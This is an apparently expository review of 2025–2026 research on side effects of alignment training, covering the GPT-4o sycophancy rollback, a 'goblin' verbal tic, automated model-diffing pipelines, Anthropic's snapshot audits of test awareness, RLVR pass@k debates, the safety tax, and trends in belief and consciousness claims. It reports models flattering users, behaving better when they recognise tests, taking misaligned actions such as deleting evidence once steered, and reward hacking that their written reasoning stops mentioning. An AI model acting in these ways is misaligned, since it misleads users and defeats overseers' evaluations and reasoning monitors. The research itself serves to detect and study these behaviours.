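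Most of the latents set aside for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. Results also varied across three training runs with different random seeds. The Communist Party latent in Qwen appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two.

Comparing a model with its own base model would help to attribute differences to alignment training. However, in preliminary experiments of this kind, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are similar latents that appear in both models' exclusive sets. Fixing some decoder vectors at zero may encourage this, because the crosscoder can then represent a shared concept as two exclusive latents, much as in latent decoupling.

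## 2025 to 2026: Side effects that reached users, and automatic comparison of releases

Most of the comparisons described so far came from research projects. Companies also compare each new version of a product with the old one before release. In 2025, two side effects got past OpenAI's checks and reached ChatGPT users. OpenAI published accounts of both, with unusual detail about which comparisons failed and which eventually revealed the cause.

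### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had trained and tested the update.

Such an update involves new alignment training with many small changes, which OpenAI tests separately and then combines. One of the changes this time was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users, like paid raters, sometimes favor agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

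Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Testing changes separately can miss a problem caused by combining them, because several changes that each make a model slightly more agreeable can together outweigh one that makes it less so. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't report any training runs that left out one change at a time, so nobody outside the company knows how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

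The combined model then went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by experienced staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | No test for sycophancy |
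| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs ratings. If training teaches a model to earn more approval, the new model will score better on a test that counts approval, whether or not its responses are better for users.

The staff testers came closest to finding the problem, although none called it sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but their tests were not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague impressions against favorable numbers, and it released the update.

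By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before a release, and said it would block a release over bad behavior even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure but would not catch an unrelated one.

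### The goblins

The next side effect was a harmless verbal tic. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" rose 52%.

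The numbers didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the first link to a cause only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common. It split ChatGPT's responses by the personality that users had selected and found that the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A habit picked up from internet text would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

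OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. It checked how the rewards differed between responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it was higher for responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

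The responses answered the same task, so a difference in subject cannot explain the result. But a response that mentions goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness. Scoring the same response with and without the mention of goblins would show whether the mention itself raised the score, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in responses to those prompts, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses to prompts without the instructions. Dierking and colleagues found the same kind of spread in their experiment on cultural values. OpenAI also uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later SFT, which may have reinforced the spread by training models to imitate any tics in those outputs. A search of GPT-5.5's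 SFT data found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and suspicious numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the behavior no longer depended on the personality setting that had produced it. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full.

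The increase in mentions of goblins was about the easiest kind of side effect to measure, because a single word identifies it. Counting every word in the responses of both releases would probably have revealed the increase, but OpenAI counted goblins only after a person had noticed them. A simple word count would not have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy, because no single word identifies it.

### VibeCheck

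Researchers have tried to automate the search for differences between two models. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) used language models to propose and test these differences. They call each difference a "vibe" and define it as a scale with two ends, such as formal and friendly.

GPT-4o first reads small batches of prompts with both models' responses and proposes scales on which the responses differ. Two LLM judges then place new pairs of responses on each scale. The score for a pair is 1 if model A's response is higher, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are equal or the scale doesn't apply. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. The average over all pairs is the separability score:

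separability = (pairs where A is higher − pairs where B is higher) / all pairs

If model A is friendlier on 50 of 100 prompts, model B on 20, and neither on 30, the score is 0.30. VibeCheck discards scales with a score below 0.05 and those on which the two judges rarely agree. It then generates new scales from the pairs that the remaining scales do not distinguish.

Dunlap and colleagues ran the system on real user conversations with Llama 3 70B and other models, including GPT-4. Llama's responses were funnier and contained more examples and more controversial statements, while GPT-4's commented more on ethics and limitations. On new pairs of responses, the scales identified which model had written which response 80% of the time, but predicted which one the user preferred only 61% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either task.

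Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with people. In an earlier study, 200 annotators read ChatGPT and human answers to the same questions, which led to a list of ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed these two because they are weaknesses of GPT models. If so, an aligned model is a poor choice for finding side effects that it also has.

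### Two automatic pipelines compared

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a VibeCheck-style pipeline with one built on an SAE. Both pipelines need only the two models' responses, so they work on commercial models. The researchers collected one response from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

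The LLM pipeline has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of responses and lists the differences.
2. The pipeline removes the models' names from these descriptions, turns them into embeddings and groups similar ones. Without the names, "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" land in the same group.
3. Gemini summarizes each group as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
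4. The pipeline restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions in the group pointed to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it drops the group.

The SAE pipeline, which Kempf and colleagues adapted from work by Nick Jiang and others, passes all the responses through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE attached. For each latent, it counts the share of each model's responses that activate it, and keeps the latents with the largest gaps between models. Gemini labels these latents and summarizes them as hypotheses. The original version used only the responses. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts because the meaning of a response like "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

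They then tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. An LLM judge saw both responses in random order and decided which one showed the behavior more strongly, or that neither did. The judge did not know which model the hypothesis named. Two numbers summarize the verdicts:

frequency = pairs where the judge chose a response / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it chose the predicted model's response / pairs where it chose a response

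Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for a rare but serious change needs to tell these two kinds of behavior apart.

The researchers compared three pairs of models. In two pairs, one model was a copy of the other with extra training. The copy of Qwen 2.5 7B had learned to give risky financial advice, and the copy of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair was the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. The table lists some of the hypotheses.

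| Models | Pipeline | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | LLM | The copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | SAE | The copy gives potentially harmful advice, often as an overly simple or confident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | LLM | The copy gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma | LLM | The copy gives much shorter responses | 97.3% | 83.0% |
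| Gemma | LLM | The copy often makes up specific facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini | LLM | The preview uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | SAE | The preview uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | LLM | The preview uses clear headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

Both pipelines found the harmful advice, though the perfect accuracy in the first row is based on about 17 of the 500 pairs. Only the LLM pipeline detected that the Qwen copy's average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, an unintended effect of the training.

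The Gemini result is closest to what a customer would want from such a tool. Google had not documented the changes, and Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of them by searching the responses for tables and equations. The share of responses with a Markdown table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with a LaTeX equation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The older version wrote more continuous prose in a more conversational tone. Outsiders cannot tell whether a change in alignment training caused these changes, or whether Google wanted more tables.

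The pipelines were less reliable on Gemini than on the specially trained copies of Qwen and Gemma. Average accuracy on Gemini was 63% for the LLM pipeline and 72% for the SAE pipeline, while both exceeded 87% on the copies. Guessing would give 50%, so a typical hypothesis was little help in telling the two Gemini versions apart. Three language models rated how interesting the hypotheses were, and all three gave the one about tables the lowest possible score.

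Overall, the two pipelines were about equally accurate. The LLM pipeline tended to describe behavior and the SAE pipeline punctuation and word choice. Kempf and colleagues also tried a method based on token probabilities. It scores each position in a response by

KL divergence between the two models / (entropy of one + entropy of the other)

Dividing by the entropies gives higher scores to positions where each model puts most of its probability on one token and the two tokens differ. If the divergence is 1 at two positions, and the entropies add up to 0.2 at the first and 4 at the second, the scores are 5 and 0.25. The researchers generated 20 continuations with each model from each of the highest-scoring positions and had an LLM describe how they differed. Nearly all the differences were in formatting, such as whether an equation was enclosed in single or double dollar signs. In one case,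 18 of the older Gemini's 20 continuations opened with almost the same heading, "How to Fix It (The Solutions)", while the preview's headings varied.

### The behavior that both pipelines missed

The Gemma copy was trained to assume its users were women, but neither pipeline detected this. Both found only real side effects of the training, namely shorter and more repetitive responses.

The copy did show the assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it questions such as what to wear to a wedding. To find out why the 1,000 prompts had not revealed it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each prompt was to do so, and only 57 looked suitable. They drew 200 responses to each of those 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of the responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the original and the copy. A further 513 prompts, picked from nearly 20,000 as the most promising,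 gave the same result.

Judging the responses was also difficult. Two responses to a request for a Morocco travel guide included almost identical advice on modest dress, "especially for women". The judge decided that one assumed a female reader and the other did not.

Collecting more responses to ordinary prompts would therefore not have helped much, and choosing better prompts requires some idea of what to look for. The pipelines might have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update, since people often tell chatbots about their plans and doubts, but nobody has tested them on it.

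Held-out prompts can show that a reported difference is real, but not how many differences a pipeline missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as both proposer and judge, so anything it tends to overlook would tend to be missed in both steps. Kempf and colleagues do not consider the methods ready for use as a safety audit on their own. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have uncovered the gender assumption.

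### Comparing training snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers have that access, as well as checkpoints from throughout training. Anthropic used both to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, and believes this was the first audit of its kind on a frontier model. The model's outputs often included remarks that a scenario looked like a test, and Anthropic wanted to know whether its internals had also changed.

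It trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint from alignment training and found that the SAE worked about as well on other checkpoints. It then ranked latents by how much their average activation rose between an early checkpoint and the final model. On scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the ten latents that rose most included several for fake or fictional content. One of these was most active on false statements and invented terms, and made output words such as "fake" and "suspicious" more likely.

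For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. Activations hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than in real use, which would make the training look more successful than it was. Anthropic therefore steered the final model away from 14 directions linked to fiction or testing, one at a time, and counted misaligned actions such as deleting evidence.

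| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented workplace temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering away from ten random latents caused no misaligned actions on the first set, so the disruption from steering is probably not the explanation. Without steering, the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and more than 40% of the second. Recognizing tests therefore seems to account for much of the improvement on the first set but little on the second. These estimates are rough because steering may not remove all of the awareness.

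Fortune (2025) reported a similar concern from Apollo Research, which tested the model independently and could not rule out that awareness of the tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

The snapshots also showed changes that Anthropic would have welcomed. On a test of sycophancy, latents for factual explanation became more active. On the tempting scenarios, a latent for mystical and often harmful AI characters became less active, which suggests a real improvement in addition to any effect of the model recognizing tests.

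### What Anthropic changed, and what happened next

The training for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had included scenarios much like the invented workplace temptations. Anthropic suspected that these scenarios had made the model more alert to being tested, and it removed them from the training for Claude Opus 4.5. It added nothing to discourage that alertness directly. Anthropic calls the result a partial success in the Opus 4.5 system card.

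The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot and found that it mentioned being tested, unprompted, about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates were 12.7% for the snapshot and 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written-out reasoning, and 17.1% and 36.3% with it. When asked directly, however, the snapshot was slightly better at telling tests from real use. As training continued, unprompted mentions became more common again, ending at about Claude Sonnet 4.5's level.

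Anthropic's best guess is that the cause was another part of the training, which taught the model to think about the motives behind a user's request. Testing the model is one possible motive. No training run without that part has confirmed this explanation. Steering the model away from test awareness increased misaligned behavior less than it had in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering away from random latents had a similar but weaker effect in some tests. Anthropic concluded that test awareness influenced the newer model less.

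A latent for blunt speech also rose substantially during the training of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic again suggests that this rise may be a by-product of training against sycophancy.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic repeated the snapshot comparison and found no particularly concerning pattern. Latents for factual accuracy and uncertainty rose on tests of honesty, and latents for AI in science fiction fell on the tempting scenarios. But comparing snapshots reveals only what changed between them, so it can miss test awareness that is high in every snapshot. Using a tool that describes activations in words, Anthropic found very high rates of unspoken test awareness in a blackmail scenario. Steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common.

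One result shows the risk of inferring a model's behavior directly from its latents. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content rose across a wide range of tests during the training of Claude Opus 4.6, yet in Anthropic's automated audits the finished model showed less spiritual behavior than Claude Opus 4.5. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first compares Opus 4.6 with an earlier point in its own training and the second compares it with Opus 4.5. But the rise in the latent would have been a poor basis for predicting how the two releases differed.

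People also have to choose which latents to inspect. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic inspected the ten that rose most on each test. Anthropic notes that a related tool, which compares models with different architectures, can produce thousands of features unique to one model in a single comparison.

Later releases continued both trends. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often gave "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. It also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. Measurements disagreed on whether Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, Anthropic found that it did, while data from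 the auditing tool Petri showed the opposite. Anthropic concluded that the Petri result was wrong.

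## 2025 to 2026: Changes in reasoning and in what the model will assert

A model that stops remarking on tests may still recognize them, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. Other effects of alignment training are similarly uncertain, because what a model writes can change without a change in how it reaches its answers. Researchers have argued about this most over RLVR, which developers use to improve reasoning but which may mainly make a model use its existing methods more often.

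### Success in one attempt and in many

The argument centers on pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If p is its chance of success in a single attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score is the average over many problems. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of k responses would include at least one of them.

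Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Across the two problems, its pass@1 is 26% and its pass@128 is 96%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@128 falls to 50%. The trained model is better for a user who asks once and worse for one who can check 128 answers.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RLVR-trained version. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%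 while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, at least one solution was sound, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They concluded that RLVR had added no new reasoning. Distillation, here meaning SFT on a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise pass@k at every k they tested.

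According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one might also expect pass@256 to fall while a model is still learning. RLVR often samples eight responses per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated p is 12.5% and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on fewer solutions. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no correct response among the eight raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

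Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, although more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable. Some of the newly solved problems may not reflect new ability, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt fails all 256 about 77% of the time.

### Which crossovers are real

Both sides had assumed that the pass@k curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested this by requiring statistical support for both an early gain and a later loss on the same problems. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for multiple tests. But many of the tests had too little statistical power to settle the matter. With 1,000 problems, a test would detect a loss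 the size of one model's estimated loss only about a fifth of the time.

The limit on response length can also create or hide a crossover, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong and base models run out more often. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model for DeepScaleR-1.5B ran out in 31% of its responses, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR. The curves did not cross at this limit. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support.

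Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Two 1.5B models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, scored 8 and 11 percentage points higher than their base models with one attempt per problem, but about 2 points lower with 128 attempts. ProRL's developers had argued that longer reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. For two 7B models, the results did not support a loss, and one of them stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128.

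The formula for the ideal trained model cannot explain the losses. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every problem, so no problem should become harder. Yang adds a sharpening step that raises each response's base probability to a power. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10% on two problems. On the first, one wrong answer has the other 90%, and on the second, 90 wrong answers have 1% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% lowers the right answer's probability to about 1% on the first problem and raises it to about 53% on the second.

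Real models diverge in a similar way. The base model for ProRL solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. About 3% of the problems became unsolvable in this way for each of the two 1.5B models, and removing them eliminated the crossover. That result is partly true by definition, because these problems make up the whole loss at 128 attempts. The responses are better evidence, since a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of responses to these problems, compared with 32% for similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. Even when Yang started ProRL's response with 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

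In a controlled experiment, Yang trained copies of one 1.5B model with SFT or with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO copies fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems, while the SFT copy led it by 24. However, the SFT copy had trained on reference solutions, which the GRPO copies lacked. The GRPO losses were also small compared with the gains. One GRPO copy scored 23 percentage points higher than the base model with one attempt per problem and about half a point lower with 4,096.

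The 2026 results therefore support a narrower conclusion than Yue and colleagues drew. RLVR can make a few problems unsolvable in practice, depending on the model and the training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that a crossover occurs if and only if the losses extend to a dense range of very hard problems. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities but may unlock new behavior near the limit of what a model can do. Yang, like Yue and colleagues, tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters, so both sets of results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

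### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

If RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, a base model given the right prompting at the right moments should perform almost as well. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by steering. This method measures how much of the difference between two models it can reproduce, which a crosscoder does not do.

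They first trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 latents, on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence it wrote. Each latent stands for a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they then found a direction that makes the base model more likely to take that step.

The hybrid model writes one token at a time. Where the base and reasoning models would choose the same token, the hybrid writes that token. Where they disagree, the SAE identifies which kind of step the reasoning model is taking, and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model's activations before the base model writes. The result is

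share recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
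| R1-Distill | SFT on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks and several model sizes, Venhoff and colleagues report average recovery of about 76% for models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones, although the individual results for the four distilled models average closer to 8%. The hybrids built from the reinforcement learning models needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens, which resembles what the Qwen Pilot Team found by swapping tokens. Steering with random directions made two of these hybrids perform worse than their base models, so the learned directions mattered.

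The recovered share doesn't show that a base model could reason this well alone, because the reasoning model runs alongside it and determines when to steer and toward which kind of step. The researchers had also fitted the steering directions to predict the reasoning model's next tokens.

The unexplained remainder is also ambiguous. The base model could lack some reasoning steps, or it could have them but a single fixed direction cannot produce them. Venhoff and colleagues favor the first possibility for the distilled models, but acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good directions. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, the bigger ones had a larger remainder on MATH500. Recovery was 95% and 83% for the two smallest and 50% and 60% for the two largest, so the average of 76% may overstate how well the explanation fits capable models.

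*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about arithmetic. It finds that RLVR improved results by changing the distribution of outputs, but did not change how the model internally represents errors in its reasoning.

### Does safety training cost reasoning accuracy?

Training a model to reason can make it less safe, and restoring its safety can then make it reason less well. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied both effects in three reasoning models built on the same 32B Qwen assistant. The assistant gave harmful answers to 16.7% of a set of harmful questions, while the reasoning models did so for 29.5% to 60.4%.

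They then fine-tuned each reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA's science questions and the share of harmful answers.

| Model | | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | GPQA accuracy | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
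| | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| R1-Distill | GPQA accuracy | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
| | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | GPQA accuracy | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

s1.1's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after DirectRefusal and to 56.3% after SafeChain. The trade-off between accuracy and safety varied by model. R1-Distill lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain, perhaps because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model. LIMO lost eight points without becoming any safer.

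Some of these losses may not reflect lost ability. DirectRefusal's identical short reasoning could train a model to stop reasoning early, even on science questions. Two experiments would help test this. One would make the trained model reason at its old length, and the other would train a control model on harmless examples with equally short reasoning. Length may not fully explain the losses, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance of safety and accuracy.

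The problem has persisted in newer models, but the training method strongly affects its size. *ThinkSafe* (2026) addresses it in Qwen3 and the R1-Distill models by steering a model to produce its own safety reasoning and then training the model on that text. This gave a favorable balance of safety and reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a short SFT stage followed by RLVR with several safety rewards, aiming to preserve general ability. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from just before to just after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop. This definition leaves out any harm that the earlier reasoning training did to safety.

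### Reward hacks that the reasoning no longer mentions

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. This works only if the model mentions the hack. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google measured what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning itself, by analyzing a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

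| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The percentages in the first two rows are relative changes. If the first row is a fair guide to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, and unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that hacking had become slightly less common.

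In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions in the main run, where hacking itself increased. It doesn't establish that the pressure caused that increase, which could also happen as a model gets better at finding flaws in the scoring.

### Beliefs about minds

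Developers also train assistants not to claim that they are conscious, because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training also changes what a model asserts about other minds. The paper studies three small models from 2024, one Llama 3 and two Gemma 2.

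For most of the work, the researchers approximated a model without safety training by removing one direction from the model's activations, rather than comparing the model with its base model. They found this direction by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Without it, a model stops refusing. In a separate test, they added a direction that separates claims to be conscious from denials.

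The table shows how much mind the models attributed to different things, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column gives the average answers of 500 people in the United States.

| Attributed to | Aligned model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
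| Natural objects | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | |

The models' professed belief in God also rose, from 4.58 to 4.81 and 5.01 on a six-point scale. On questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans, both changes moved the models' answers closer to people's. Removing the refusal direction had no significant effect on tests of reasoning about what other people think, so the models had not lost that ability.

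The word "restores" in the title fits the results for animals better than those for chatbots, technology and natural objects. For those three, the aligned models were already close to people's answers, and both changes moved them further away. Adding the consciousness direction made the models attribute about as much mind to technology as to humans, which looks more like a general push toward higher ratings than a return to human beliefs. Asking the same models to rate physical properties, such as durability, would show whether the changes raise all kinds of ratings.

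The only direct before-and-after comparison, on Llama 3 8B, is better evidence that alignment training had an effect. Kim and colleagues measured the angle between the model's direction for refusing harmful requests and its direction for attributing minds. The angle widened from 100 degrees in the base model to 110 in the aligned one, so the two directions became more opposed. The angle between the refusal direction and a direction for reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed at 86 degrees. A control that replaced mental properties with physical or functional ones found no significant shift. These results show that alignment training changed how one model represents these subjects, but they don't establish that training against claims of consciousness caused the change, a question Kim and colleagues leave to future work.

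### Cognitive biases that depend on pretraining

A change in a model's judgments can first appear after alignment training and still depend on pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They measured most of these biases by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to a version containing a detail that should not affect the answer.

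They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on the datasets that developers had used for each, training every combination of model and dataset with three different random seeds. If the fine-tuning data determined the biases, models that shared a dataset should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining determined them, the similarity should be between models that shared a base model.

Grouping by base model fit better than grouping by fine-tuning dataset. Itzhak and colleagues measured the fit with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but both scores are low, so it left much of the variation unexplained. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

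The results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, show how the two stages interact. On questions with valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive.

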